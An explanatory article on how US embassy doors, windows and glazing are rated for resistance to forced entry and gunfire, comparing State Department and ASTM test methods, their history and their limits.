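# Forced-entry resistance ratings for embassies and government buildings

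## What a forced-entry rating is and why embassies use one

A forced-entry rating is the number of minutes for which a door, window, wall or other building part resisted a defined team of attackers with defined tools. To measure this, a laboratory fixes the part in a frame and times the team's attack on it. The US State Department uses these ratings to specify doors and windows for its embassies and consulates. ASTM, which publishes technical standards for industry, has a similar test for commercial, government and military buildings.

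A "15-minute door" has resisted one specific kind of attack for 15 minutes. In the State Department's test, as the manufacturer Thermosash summarizes it in *US Department of State SD-STD-01.01* (2022), six people with an extended range of tools try to make an opening big enough for the test shape, a rigid block that represents a human body. The door earns the rating if they fail within 15 minutes. The rating doesn't measure protection against a larger team, a tool that isn't on the test's list, a truck, a bomb, or an employee who opens the door from inside.

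The rating also applies only to one design, mounted in one way. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3038, restricts each result to the size, construction and mounting that the laboratory tested, and a maker who changes the design has to test again. The rating therefore belongs to an element, meaning a complete building part as installed. For a door, that includes the frame, hinges and locks, so a strong door leaf has no rating if it is mounted in a different, flimsier frame.

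The rated time is a minimum. The test team usually stops when the chosen time runs out, so a door with a 15-minute rating might have lasted 16 minutes or two hours if the test had continued.

### Tools, numbers and skill

According to ASTM, whether an attack succeeds within a given time depends on the threat, which is defined by the attackers' tools and devices, the number of attackers, and the sophistication of the attack. A related standard for security glass, *Standard Test Method for Security Glazing Materials And Systems*, uses slightly different factors: tools, techniques and available time. Under that standard, testers fix the tools and techniques and let the time vary.

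A rating in minutes therefore applies only to the conditions of the test. If the attackers had better tools or twice as many people, the time would probably fall, but the rating can't be used to work out by how much. The same number of minutes can also mean different things on different scales. The State Department's five-minute rating assumes two attackers, while ASTM uses six at every level.

ASTM based its test on a spontaneous mob with readily available hand tools. The first two factors, a team of six and a closed list of tools, follow from that. Sophistication fits the scenario less well. A real mob has no drawings of the building, whereas the director of an ASTM test receives a full set of plans beforehand and steers the team to the places most likely to fail. The test team is therefore better informed than the mob it represents. It is also less well equipped than a crew that planned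 its attack and brought tools for it, so the rating shouldn't reassure anyone who expects such a crew.

### Delay and keeping people out

ASTM cautions that its procedure cannot establish or confirm the "absolute prevention" of forced entry, and the glazing standard includes almost the same caution. This matters in practice because a rated element is meant to delay an attacker, and the delay is useful only if someone makes use of it.

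Suppose a burglar attacks the back door of a pharmacy. The door, with its frame, hinges and lock, is one element. The envelope is everything that encloses the shop, including the walls, floor, roof, doors, display window and skylight. The burglar needs four minutes to get through the back door, and this time is the delay. The alarm rings at the first blow and the police arrive nine minutes later, which is the response time, so the burglar has five minutes inside. If the door took twelve minutes to get through, the police would arrive three minutes before the burglar got in.

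A stronger back door helps only if the burglar tries to break in there. If the display window takes one minute to get through, the expensive new door adds no protection. If the alarm sounds only once the burglar is inside, the delay from the door is over before the police hear of the break-in. And if the police are not coming, the better door does little more than delay the burglary.

A forced-entry rating is the length of time that a test team tried and failed to break through in a laboratory. Planners who treat it as the delay, meaning the time that real attackers would need to get in, are assuming that those attackers will resemble the test team.

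### Why a mob became the design threat

For US embassies, the assumption came from the attacks of late 1979, when mobs assaulted the embassies in Tehran, Islamabad and Tripoli within a few weeks. The State Department had run a security program since 1973, but that program controlled entrances, lobbies and visa halls to stop terrorist groups from taking over a building, as one did in Kuala Lumpur in 1975. It was not designed to keep out a crowd breaking its way in. In 1980 the department began the Security Enhancement Program for the posts it considered most exposed to uncontrolled mob violence.

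*The Inman Report* (1985), by the Advisory Panel on Overseas Security, gives a second reason for that program besides the assaults themselves: some foreign governments had shown that they could not or would not protect the missions on their soil. This mattered because international law makes the host government responsible for guarding an embassy, and in practice its police and soldiers are the response force. Help could therefore take a long or unknown time to arrive, or never come. Even if the embassy's own government cannot shorten the response time, it can delay the attackers for longer, which gives staff a chance to reach a safe area and hold out there while others negotiate or send help.

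There is also a general argument for designing against the kinds of attack that have already happened. A committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, studied embassy design at about the same time. Its report, *Design Criteria for a New Generation of U.S. Embassy Buildings*, based its picture of the threat on the historical record and did not try to predict the worst attack an embassy might face. The committee noted that military criteria sometimes start from the maximum possible event. It preferred what it called practical design assumptions, with a minimum level of protection for every post and stronger measures where a site analysis called for them. It acknowledged that by fixing a level of resistance, the State Department accepts the risk of attacks that exceed it.

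This approach works fairly well against mobs. Mob attacks are a recurring threat, they are loud enough that everyone knows when one has begun, and the attackers mostly use what they can carry. A stronger door can realistically hold them off for a few more minutes. It can't do the same against a truck full of explosives, which was the next threat to emerge.

### Why blast and distance have rules of their own

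Suicide bombers in vehicles attacked a series of US installations in the Middle East, including the embassy in Beirut in April 1983 and again in September 1984, after it had moved to another building. The Secretary of State then asked an advisory panel led by retired admiral Bobby Inman to review the whole security system. Its report came out in June 1985.

The State Department was the only major foreign affairs agency with published physical security standards, and the Advisory Panel on Overseas Security found them reasonable for the office building itself. The standards were meant to impede forced entry and to protect staff from terrorism and mobs. They gave much less guidance on the walls, gates, guards and barriers that keep vehicles away from the building.

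Distance matters most against a vehicle bomb. The Advisory Panel on Overseas Security observed that perimeter defenses work against a suicide vehicle only where there is enough space to keep it from getting close, and many embassies stood directly on busy streets that nobody could close. A forced-entry test measures how long one element, such as a door, withstands people attacking it by hand. An explosion loads a whole side of the building in an instant, and the remedies are a stronger structure and more distance from the vehicle, called setback. Neither kind of protection substitutes for the other, so a 60-minute door does not make up for having only twenty feet between an embassy and a public road.

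Open ground around an embassy does not replace a forced-entry-resistant door, because a crowd can walk across a hundred feet of lawn. The National Academies committee called the site the most important physical aspect of an embassy's security, but added that site measures could not provide all the protection needed.

The panel concluded that 126 of the department's 262 posts needed replacement or major renovation, at a cost of nearly $3.5 billion over five budget years. Much of this never happened. *The Foreign Service Journal* (2005) blamed fading memories of Beirut, a Congress that went back on promised funds, and senior officials reluctant to give up landmark buildings in city centers or to apply one standard everywhere. Work on doors and windows made more progress. In 1993 the department issued Revision G of SD-STD-01.01, its standard for certifying building parts against forced entry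 and gunfire. ASTM's 2021 method still cites that revision.

In August 1998, terrorists bombed the embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. The attacks killed over 220 people and injured 4,000, according to *Embassy Construction* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The State Department afterwards judged that more than 85 percent of its facilities did not meet its security standards.

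Congress responded with the Secure Embassy Construction and Counterterrorism Act of 1999. The act requires a new diplomatic site to have at least 100 feet of setback and co-location, meaning that US government staff at the post work on the same site. Neither requirement specifies how many minutes a building must resist forced entry. GAO's *Embassy Security* (2008) lists the five standards that the department regards as key for protecting its offices: the setback, walls or fences that are hard to climb, barriers against ramming vehicles, blast-resistant construction, and controlled access at the perimeter. Rated doors and windows are not among the five, but the report includes them among the upgrades that the department makes to buildings it cannot soon replace.

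The construction program that followed the bombings had produced 99 embassies by late 2024, for about $40 billion, according to GAO's *Embassy Management* (2024).

### Who sets the rules and who builds

In 1985 nearly 800 State Department employees worked on security in half a dozen different units, and the Inman panel thought that dividing the work this way was a cause of failure. The panel asked for a single service under an Assistant Secretary, which led to the Bureau of Diplomatic Security. The bureau runs the certification program for doors, windows and other elements, and its specialists check that designs for buildings abroad apply the security standards correctly.

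The Bureau of Overseas Buildings Operations acquires, designs, builds and maintains the buildings. According to the State Department's *Constructive Diplomacy*, it was the Office of Foreign Buildings Operations until the department raised it to a bureau in the reforms that followed the 1998 bombings. The property now comprises about 9,000 owned and 16,000 leased assets in about 290 places. A reorganization chart that the State Department (2025) proposed in May kept both bureaus under their existing names, side by side beneath the Under Secretary for Management.

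The Overseas Security Policy Board writes the common standards. More than 20 agencies with staff abroad are members, and the Assistant Secretary for Diplomatic Security chairs it, according to the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 1*. The Board seems to have grown out of an informal working group that the Inman panel found meeting without a charter.

The Board's standards do not have the force of statute, unlike the setback and co-location rules of the 1999 act. A post needs a waiver if it cannot meet the act and an exception if it cannot meet the Board's standards, according to the State Department inspector general's *Review of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Physical Security Waivers and Exceptions* (2024). Amendments in 2022 made the act more flexible by letting the Secretary of State exempt staff in some types of facility from co-location and decide how high the threat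 at a post must be before the act applies.

According to the same review, the department grades every post as critical, high, medium or low on six kinds of threat, including political violence, crime and two forms of terrorism. These grades and the type of building determine which standards apply. This system addresses the Inman panel's objection that the standards of its day bore no direct relation to the threat at a post.

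That chain ends in a number of minutes. In a 2002 rule, USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, required its missions to install 15-minute doors wherever the State Department's handbook called for five-minute ones. The doors also had to be FE/BR, the department's label for elements certified against both forced entry and bullets. The rule made the same change from five minutes to 15 for window grilles, but without the ballistic requirement. USAID could raise the forced-entry requirement by changing only the number of minutes, because the test standard already defined the attackers and their tools.

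The current version of that standard is Revision H of SD-STD-01.01, dated June 2020, which Diplomatic Security treats as proprietary. Commercial laboratories approved by the bureau carry out the tests. The State Department (2024) added two laboratories to the approved list that December and repeated that, to qualify, a laboratory must show that it understands the standard and be able and willing to test for both forced entry and gunfire.

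## The timed attack test: State Department and ASTM versions

Because Revision H of the State Department's standard is proprietary, anyone who wants a copy has to request it by email from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, according to the department's *Updated List of Approved Labs* (2026). The bureau's public notices about the revision don't include the length of the attacks or the number of people who take part.

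Outsiders know more about the previous version, Revision G (Amended), which dates from 1993. *Forced Entry Resistant Components* (USACE, 2009), a US Army Corps of Engineers template for military building contracts, briefly summarizes it. The template's reference list, which the Corps checked in April 2026, still names the 1993 version. *Forced Entry Testing of Five-Minute Walls* (Malone and Watt, 1996), by two engineers at an Army Corps research station, describes in detail how they ran the test for the State Department. The publicly known levels, team sizes and test shapes therefore come from Revision G, and the department may have changed some of them in 2020.

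ASTM's F3038 is easier to obtain because anyone can buy the 13-page document. ASTM first approved the method in 2014 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, ASTM F3038-21(2026), is dated October 15, 2026. In ASTM's numbering, 21 is the year of the last revision and 2026 is the year of reapproval, so the 2021 rules still apply.

The two tests have the same basic design but differ in the numbers.

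| | State Department, Revision G (Amended) | ASTM F3038 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 5, 15 and 60 minutes | 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, or another time that the user specifies |
| Attackers | Two at 5 minutes, six at 15 and 60 minutes | Six at every level |
| Test shape | A box of 12 × 12 × 8 inches or a cylinder 12 inches across and 12 inches long | An elliptical cylinder of 400 × 225 mm, 300 mm high |
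| Result | A certificate from the State Department | A report from an accredited laboratory |

The USACE template is inconsistent about the size of the State Department's teams. A table lists two attackers at every level, while the text beside it gives two, six and six. The text is almost certainly right, because the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's *SentryGlas FEBR Information Release* (2016) also describes a team of six, as does the Thermosash summary of the 15-minute test.

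### Why six attackers

*Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026), a US Department of Defense guidance document, explains that the number is six because that is the most people who can work together effectively on a single opening and still have room to use their tools.

A mob of 200 is therefore less than 33 times as dangerous to one door as the test team is. But unlike the team, it can replace people as they tire and attack several doors and windows at once, so their delay times run concurrently.

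The same argument doesn't support the State Department's team of two. A real crowd could easily have six people attacking a five-minute door, and a planner can't tell from the rating how long the door would last against them.

This also means the State Department's levels are further apart in effort than in minutes. Two people working for five minutes put in ten minutes of labor. Six people working for 15 minutes put in 90, and six people working for an hour put in 360. It's a crude measure, since people often take turns at the same spot, but by this count a 15-minute door has withstood nine times the effort of a five-minute door. On ASTM's scale, where the team is always six, the step from five to 15 minutes only triples the effort.

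Engineers can't replace a live attack test with calculations. According to DoD, attackers can combine tools, group sizes and working times in too many ways for anyone to predict the outcome completely, so laboratories experienced in forced-entry testing have to simulate the attack.

### The specimen and its mounting

Under F3038, the laboratory tests a complete, full-size product with its final finish, locks, hinges, and the anchor bolts that will hold it to the building. The specimen must represent normal production, so a maker can't send in a specially strengthened one. If two windows will be joined in the building, the laboratory tests them joined. The buyer or other user of the product chooses the specimen's size.

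Besides the plans that the test director receives, F3038 requires the laboratory's final report to include time-stamped drawings, which someone must check against the specimen. Years later, an inspector can use those drawings to check whether the door on a building site matches the one the laboratory tested.

The mounting can affect the result as much as the product does. A door bolted into a massive steel frame might last longer than it would in a real wall, while a loose frame might give way and make a good door perform badly. ASTM therefore requires a fixture that behaves like a permanent steel or concrete structure and makes the specimen neither stronger nor weaker. The laboratory can't run the test unless it can follow the manufacturer's installation instructions. Where builders normally fit a product into a slightly larger opening, the laboratory leaves a gap of about 5 mm on every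 side.

In 1995, Malone and Watt designed steel frames to keep their wall panels from shifting during the attack. They also wanted the frames to approximate the way builders usually anchor such walls.

A rating therefore assumes that the surrounding wall is about as firm as the fixture. It also assumes mild weather, since ASTM tests specimens at 22 °C, plus or minus seven degrees, after they have reached a steady temperature. The test doesn't measure how the same window performs in the much hotter and colder places where some embassies stand.

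Before the attack begins, the laboratory checks that doors and other moving parts work. It opens, closes and locks the door five times, then applies a load near the locks to see whether the door stays shut. A door that fails this check fails the whole test. Nobody may modify or strengthen the door after the check. Without this step, a manufacturer could in principle earn a high rating for a door fastened too heavily to use.

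### Who chooses the point of attack

The test director uses the plans to decide where the attack begins. Under F3038, the director also looks for the tools and methods most likely to defeat the specimen within the chosen time. This makes the rating more conservative than it would be if six people just attacked the middle of a door.

The six attackers on the ASTM team know much less about the specimen than the director, who can instruct them throughout the test. They may not inspect the specimen before the test or during breaks, and they may not discuss how the attack is going. A manufacturer can also bar anyone who helped build or install the specimen from taking part.

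Malone and Watt gave their attackers more information. Before each test, the deputy test director told the two attackers how the panel was built and showed them the general area to attack.

In both versions, the results depend on the judgment and strength of the people carrying out the attack. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security wrote that because its protocol uses a six-man team with readily available hand tools, "it is not an empirical test." The test is empirical in the usual sense, since it relies on observation, but the bureau probably meant that it doesn't apply a measured, repeatable force, as a machine would. A different team might need a few minutes more or less to get through the same door, and a single passing result doesn't show how large that variation is.

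### The timed assault

Malone and Watt's account illustrates what happens on the day of a test. The attackers first checked that every tool on the list was present and working. The deputy director made sure the panel was firmly mounted, and the photographers tested their equipment. A digital clock with eight-inch numerals hung directly above the panel, where everyone could see it and the main video camera could record it.

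The attack began when the deputy director shouted "GO." He called out each minute and counted down the last ten seconds. The attackers could try to push the test shape through whenever they thought the hole was big enough. He stopped the attack and noted the time if the shape went through, and otherwise stopped it at five minutes.

The deputy director could extend the test after consulting the State Department's representatives. If they thought it worthwhile, the attackers rested for a few minutes and then continued in the same place for another five. A second or third round shows how far a panel exceeded its target, which an ordinary pass does not. ASTM also permits extra testing if the manufacturer and end user agree, and the laboratory must document the extra time separately.

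F3038 limits the team to a fixed list of tools during the assault. All of them must be available throughout, and each attacker may choose among them. The tools must be free of defects at the start. If the specimen damages one, the team has to continue without it, and the test director can't authorize a replacement. No part of a tool may be on the far side of the plane that marks the attacked face, and the team can't retrieve a tool it drops there.

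These rules make the test harder for the team than a similar attack might be for a mob. If the team's only tool of some type breaks in the tenth minute, the team has to finish the test without it, while a real crowd might have a spare. But a fixed supply of tools makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. If one laboratory had unlimited replacements and another had none, the same door could get different ratings.

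The team members may take turns to limit fatigue. In tests longer than 15 minutes, they may also stop to rest for five minutes after every 15 minutes of continuous work. The rests don't count toward the rated time, so a 30-minute test with one rest takes 35 minutes in total, and a 60-minute test with three rests takes 75.

Because the 60-minute rating excludes rests, it could mislead a planner in either direction. Six attackers who tire as the test team does would need up to 75 minutes to break through. A large crowd could attack without stopping by swapping in fresh people, who would be less tired than the test team in its last 15 minutes. It is safer to plan for 60 minutes, without adding time for rests.

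The time also excludes safety inspections and photography. ASTM's count is close to what testers call working time, the part of a test when tools are being applied, excluding rests and tool changes. But F3038 has no exemption for tool changes, so the clock presumably keeps running during them. Time spent pulling at the specimen with bare hands also counts. Attackers may not use a safety stop to clear debris away from the specimen, because that would give them a hidden advantage.

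### A full attack on every component

ASTM requires a separate attack on each dissimilar component, lasting the full time at the chosen level. A team that spent 15 minutes on a door's panel would learn very little about its other components, such as the hinges.

Suppose a door has three dissimilar components and its maker wants a 60-minute rating. The team's three attacks take three hours in total, or three hours and 45 minutes with every rest included. A door that passes has resisted much more work than its rating suggests, although no component has had to hold for more than an hour.

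Generally, nobody may repair or replace anything during or between attacks. But damage from one attack could make the next one unfairly easy, so the test director may allow limited repairs to a component that the team has finished with if they are necessary to test another component fairly. The repairs may not make the untested component stronger or weaker, and the laboratory must document them.

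The State Department's test has also involved more than one attack on the same specimen. In Malone and Watt's series, the attackers attempted entry at different places on each of several panels, with a new five-minute period for each attempt.

### When the element fails

To defeat the element, the attackers have to get a test shape through the hole, but they don't have to climb through it themselves. In the State Department's test, they have to pass either the box or the cylinder completely through. In ASTM's test, one team member has to push the entire test shape behind the plane of the attacked face, using only their hands. If time runs out before the shape is through, the team has not defeated the element, even if the hole is the right size.

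Testing with a rigid shape gives a clearer result than testing with a person, since a slim attacker might squeeze through a gap that would stop a larger one. It also avoids sending people through broken glass. Because the window fails only if the shape passes through, damage alone doesn't count, and a window that is cracked from edge to edge and no longer usable can still earn its rating.

The smallest opening the State Department's box fits through is 12 by 8 inches, or about 620 square centimeters. ASTM's shape, pushed through lengthwise, needs an opening of 300 by 225 mm, or 675 square centimeters, which is about 9 percent larger. All else being equal, the State Department's attackers have slightly less material to remove. This difference probably matters less than the number of attackers, but it is another reason to name the test when giving a rating in minutes.

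Both tests measure how long it takes to make an opening large enough for a person to get through. Neither measures how long it takes before someone inside is in danger or before an attacker can throw something through a smaller hole.

### From several times to one rating

After the last attack, the laboratory turns the results, one for each component, into a single rating. Under ASTM's rule, it uses the lowest result and rounds a time between two levels down to the lower one.

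Suppose a manufacturer and a buyer choose the 15-minute level but agree to let each attack continue until the team gets through. Component A holds for 62 minutes, B for 33 and C for 17. C has the lowest time, and 17 minutes rounds down to 15, so the whole element gets a 15-minute rating.

Attackers need only one opening, and the test director would plan to send them to C, so the average of the three times, about 37 minutes, would be misleading. Making component A twice as strong would leave the rating at 15 minutes, but redesigning C to hold for 33 minutes would raise it to 30.

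Rounding down loses more information at the higher levels, which are further apart. ASTM's scale has no standard level between 30 and 60 minutes, and the State Department's has none between 15 and 60. An element that would last 50 minutes against the State Department's six attackers can get only a 15-minute rating. ASTM also lets users specify their own time, so a buyer whose guards need 20 minutes to arrive can ask for a 20-minute test. Otherwise, that buyer would have to pay for a 30-minute product, or read the full test report for a 15-minute product and hope it had lasted at least 20.

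The result also depends on the level the manufacturer chose at the start. If it had chosen 30 minutes in the example, C would have given way 13 minutes too early. Under F3038, a product fails if the test shape gets through within the required time. The rule about rounding down could mean that the product still qualifies for 15 minutes, but the wording isn't entirely clear. The stricter reading seems better, and under it the product fails and the manufacturer has to seek the lower rating in another test.

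### Laboratories and witnesses

F3038 calls for an independent laboratory accredited by a recognized body under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. To get on the State Department's own list, a laboratory must also show that it can meet established industry practices and communicate effectively with the bureau's research staff.

The State Department added Susquehanna Labs to the list in April 2026, after the two additions of December 2024. The undated *Threat Resistance Testing Fact Sheet* from Intertek, a testing company, describes the company's research center as one of five approved laboratories. Because few laboratories can run the test, a manufacturer with a new product may have to wait for one.

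Approval doesn't guarantee a laboratory any work. The State Department's *DS Approval of the National Institute for Aviation Research* (2015), the letter in which the bureau approved a laboratory in Wichita, Kansas, stated that the laboratory would have to compete with the other approved laboratories for every certification test. Manufacturers choose among the laboratories on the list. This gives a laboratory some reason to please its customers, which it could do by using a lenient test director or a half-hearted team.

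According to *Department of State Forced Entry Testing*, a listing for NTS, another testing company, State Department personnel witness all of the testing at the company's approved facility. In 1995, too, the department's representatives observed every attack to make sure that the team followed the procedure. Under F3038, no government official has to be present. ASTM relies instead on accreditation and on the record of the test. The laboratory has to include all of its video in the report, so a buyer who doubts the result can see how hard the team worked.

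### The certificate

For an ASTM test, the laboratory sends the end user a final report with the specimen's configuration, the test data, photographs, a narrative of the test and a note of anything abnormal.

The State Department decides for itself which products to certify, using laboratory results as evidence. Malone and Watt did not say which of their panels deserved certification and left that to the department's buildings office. Today the Bureau of Diplomatic Security certifies products and identifies them by model number. It also develops its own designs, which is the main purpose of its forced-entry and ballistic program, according to a contract notice on BidNet Direct.

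A certificate is useful to a builder only if the product delivered matches the one tested. The USACE template requires manufacturers on military projects to supply duplicates of items that have passed the test. They must submit the test report and a certificate, and the government's contracting officer must approve both before the product goes to the site. The manufacturer must also certify that the product will provide the specified resistance if the builders follow the manufacturer's installation instructions. This certification matters because nobody will test the door after it is installed.

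The template accepts locks and hinges that are "the same or equal" to those on the tested door, whereas ASTM F3038 allows no change.

### Why a new design needs a new rating

ASTM requires a new test when a design changes, even if the change is only a new hinge or a slightly thicker panel, because the rating is the time the weakest component lasts and the components affect one another. A heavier panel puts more load on its hinges, and a different lock may require a different cutout in the frame. A change that strengthens one component can create a new weakest point somewhere else, and the laboratory has to run another attack test to find out how long that point lasts.

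The drawback is that even an obvious improvement requires another round of attacks. The State Department has been more flexible. In December 2019, its Bureau of Diplomatic Security tested several new kinds of laminated glass, which passed at the 15-minute level. In *Notice to Manufacturers*, David Sparrowgrove (2020), who headed the bureau's physical security division, told nine manufacturers to apply for a Technical Review if they wanted to use the glass. The bureau would then examine the new design. A product that passed the review would get a new model number, and its maker would not have to repeat the tests.

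The same process allowed a project to use thicker glass or a deeper frame than the tested minimum. The bureau had already attacked the glass itself, so the process did not bypass testing altogether. The bureau also refused in advance to let manufacturers replace the new material between the layers with an older one.

The two systems also treat size differently. An ASTM rating covers only the size tested. The bureau had found that larger samples of its laminated glass did at least as well as smaller ones, and it set an upper limit of roughly 6 by 12 feet for the glass in certified products. The bureau's approach is more practical for architects, who rarely want every window in a building to be the same size, but it depends on engineering judgment about untested sizes.

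A product can also get worse while its design stays the same. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security first announced an earlier type of laminated glass in 2009, after it had done well under the State Department's protocol. Some later products that used it failed. The bureau reported that a major cause in most of these cases was that the glass company had not bonded the layers properly. It advised manufacturers to control the process closely and to test the bond on samples. It also strengthened the recommended design in 2016, based on the tests since 2009, so faulty workmanship may not have been the only problem.

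## Gunfire and the ballistic rating

The State Department's FE/BR label covers gunfire as well as forced entry. A ballistic rating specifies the ammunition, the speed of the bullet and the number of shots, rather than a time in minutes as a forced-entry rating does. An element passes only if it stops every shot.

A ballistic test is not timed, because a bullet gets through in a fraction of a second or not at all. In a real attack, shooters can fire from beyond the perimeter, and guards have no chance to detect them before the first shot, according to the Defense Department's Unified Facilities Supplement *Design to Resist Direct Fire Weapons Effects* (2026). A bullet-resistant door therefore has to stop bullets before anyone can respond.

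Manufacturers sometimes conflate the two ratings. Thermosash explains "15FE/BR" as 15 minutes of resistance to forced entry and bullets, but the 15 minutes apply only to the forced-entry test. In the ballistic test, the window stopped a fixed number of rounds, probably far fewer than a group with rifles could fire in 15 minutes.

### The State Department's levels

The Unified Facilities Supplement lists three ballistic levels for SD-STD-01.01. At the lowest level, Minimum, the laboratory fires 9 mm rounds at submachine-gun velocity. At the Rifle level it fires 7.62 mm and 5.56 mm military rifle rounds, and at the Rifle AP level it fires armor-piercing rifle rounds. Each level also includes 12-gauge buckshot, but the buckshot is optional at the lowest level in USACE's *Bullet-Resistant Components* (2009), the companion to its template for forced-entry products.

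The supplement doesn't identify the revision behind these levels, so they may predate Revision H.

Commercial buyers more often use UL 752, from the US safety-testing organization UL, or NIJ 0108.01, from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice. The table groups the levels by type of weapon.

| Weapon | State Department | UL 752, Levels 1–10 | NIJ 0108.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
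| Handgun | No separate level | Levels 1–3: three shots | Types I, II-A and II: five shots with each of two rounds |
| 9 mm submachine gun | Minimum: at least three shots, plus buckshot | Level 6: five shots | Type III-A: five shots, plus five from a .44 Magnum handgun |
| Rifle, ordinary ammunition | Rifle: 7.62 mm and 5.56 mm rounds, plus buckshot | Levels 4 and 5: one shot; Levels 7 and 8: five shots | Type III: five shots |
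| Rifle, armor-piercing ammunition | Rifle AP: three shots, plus buckshot | Level 9: one shot | Type IV: one shot |
| .50-caliber rifle | None | Level 10: one shot | None |

Levels in the same row are similar but not interchangeable. The State Department's Minimum level and NIJ's Type III-A both use a 9 mm bullet traveling at 1,350 to 1,450 feet per second. But NIJ's bullet is about 8 percent heavier and has a copper alloy jacket instead of a steel one, and its test requires five shots instead of three. A window that passed one test would have a good chance of passing the other, but its maker would still have to run the second test to know.

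The number of shots matters because stopping a bullet is partly a matter of chance. Engineers define a target's ballistic limit velocity as the speed at which a bullet has a 50 percent chance of perforating it. If test bullets traveled at that speed and each shot were independent, the target would pass a one-shot test half the time, a three-shot test one time in eight, and a five-shot test one time in 32. A pass against a single armor-piercing round, as in UL Level 9 or NIJ Type IV, is therefore weaker evidence than a pass against three. In reality, each shot damages the target, so the longer tests are probably harder than this calculation suggests.

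A higher UL level also doesn't always mean more protection. Level 5 tests glass against one military rifle round, while Level 6 uses five submachine-gun rounds, each with about a fifth of the rifle round's energy. Glass that passes Level 6 might therefore fail Level 5.

UL has since dropped the numbered levels. The 12th edition of UL 752 instead has 16 designations, four for handguns, ten for rifles and two for shotguns, and notes that they are not listed in order of severity. Chavez (2024) explains in *What Does It Take to Stop a Speeding Bullet?* that the new names also make it easy to tell which edition a laboratory used. Buyers will see both systems for some time, because the Defense Department's 2026 supplement still uses Levels 1 to 10.

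Even a precise designation applies only to the round it specifies. The National Institute of Justice's 1985 *Ballistic Resistant Protective Materials*, which contains NIJ 0108.01, warns that armor which stops a standard test round may not stop a faster round of the same caliber.

### Where the shots go

For the State Department's lowest level, USACE gives a minimum of three shots, plus one at each specified location. Thermosash describes "many rounds" in set patterns on both the door and its frame. These public summaries do not list the locations.

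Under NIJ's public rules, the laboratory fires from five meters at a sample at least 12 inches square. Each bullet must strike within five degrees of head-on and at least 5 cm from the edge and from any earlier hit. The laboratory spaces the hits as evenly as it can to test every part of the sample. A shot that is too fast or lands too close to another hit still counts if the sample stops it, because that test is harder than the rules require.

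Temperature can also affect the result. Some protocols include shots at glazing that is cold, at ambient temperature and hot, according to the National Glass Association's *Bullet Resistant Glazing* (2022).

### Perforation and spall

A hole matters in a forced-entry test only once the test shape fits through it, whereas an element fails a ballistic test if a bullet makes a hole of any size right through it. The element can also fail the ballistic test without such a hole.

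When a bullet hits a window, it sends a shock wave through the material. The wave reflects from the inner surface and can break pieces off it. These pieces, called spall, can injure a person behind the window even if the bullet does not pass through.

The laboratory detects both kinds of failure with a thin sheet, called a witness panel or witness plate, placed behind the sample. NIJ uses aluminum half a millimeter thick, 15 cm behind the sample. After each shot, someone checks the sheet for holes with a 60-watt light bulb. If light shines through, the sample has failed, whether the bullet or a piece of the sample made the hole.

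UL 752 uses cardboard to check for flying fragments. According to Intertek, fragments must not embed in the cardboard or damage it, and the shots must not leave a hole big enough for the weapon's muzzle. A few flakes that leave no mark on the cardboard would presumably be acceptable. Most written specifications are stricter and require "no spall", according to BNP Media's *Design to Protect*, a course for architects.

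The public summaries don't include the State Department's limit on spall. According to USACE, a material usually fails if a bullet penetrates it completely or if it produces enough spall to injure a person standing behind it. USACE also notes that some standards consider whether the item still works after the shooting.

### Whether the laboratory shoots first

The ballistic and forced-entry ratings interact because glazing that stops a bullet can still be damaged. Some of the bullet's energy cracks the glass and separates its layers, which may make the window easier to break with hand tools.

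Two windows can both have a 15-minute rating and a rifle rating but have been tested differently. A laboratory might shoot the first window and then give the same specimen to the attack team, but use a fresh specimen of the second window for the attack. Only the first window's 15 minutes include the effect of the bullet damage. That result is much more useful if a mob includes people with guns, but a buyer who sees only the ratings can't tell the windows apart.

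Public documents don't make clear which of these the State Department does. The USACE forced-entry template confirms that SD-STD-01.01 contains a combined forced-entry and ballistic procedure, but doesn't give the order of the tests or the number of specimens. A buyer would have to ask the Bureau of Diplomatic Security or read the laboratory's report.

Under ASTM F1233, a standard for security glass, a laboratory can shoot the specimen, attack it physically, or shoot it and then attack it. A result is therefore incomplete unless the report states which option the laboratory used.

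H.P. White Laboratory, a private testing company, wrote separate ballistic and forced-entry procedures for use together. According to UFGS 11025, an older military template, testers could shoot the samples before the forced-entry test and then attack them without repairing the damage. The forced-entry procedure had six attackers and levels of 15 and 60 minutes, much like the State Department's. This resemblance is weak evidence that the department also shoots samples first. H.P. White has since closed, but manufacturers may still cite its procedures.

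None of these documents gives the number of minutes the gunfire removes from a forced-entry rating. The loss probably varies a lot between products, since some bullet-resistant glazing is all glass, some is glass bonded to polycarbonate, and some is all plastic.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A steel window grille can keep people out for 15 minutes, but bullets can pass between its bars. This is presumably why USAID's 2002 rule required a ballistic rating for doors but not for grilles.

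Many ballistic tests cover only a material. A 12-inch square of glass can earn an NIJ rating, and laboratories generally test bullet-resistant glazing without its frame. USACE warns that a designer who relies on such a test can call the material bullet-resistant but has no assurance that the frame, fasteners and anchors will also resist bullets. The USACE template suggests either choosing a standard that tests complete assemblies or requiring certification for every material and connection.

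UL partly closes this gap by certifying frames as well as glazing. A builder can install Level 1 glazing from one listed manufacturer in a Level 1 frame from another. That combination may be enough against bullets, but testers may never have attacked it with tools.

At the Defense Department's low level of protection against gunfire, designers hide people and assets behind hedges, fences or other buildings rather than trying to stop bullets, on the assumption that attackers won't shoot at what they can't see. A hedge can provide this concealment, but it adds almost nothing to the time a mob needs to break in.

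A project that needs both forced-entry and ballistic resistance therefore has to specify each one. The Army Corps has separate templates for the two threats, and it tells designers to combine and substantially alter them when a building faces both.

### Entry after a shooting: ASTM F3561

Neither rating covers a lone attacker who shoots a glass door with a rifle to weaken it and then breaks through, a common fear in schools and offices. ASTM published a test for this in 2022, the *Standard Test Method for Forced-Entry-Resistance of Fenestration Systems*, and revised it in 2023 and 2025. In the standard, usually cited as F3561, "fenestration" means windows, doors, skylights and similar parts of a building's exterior.

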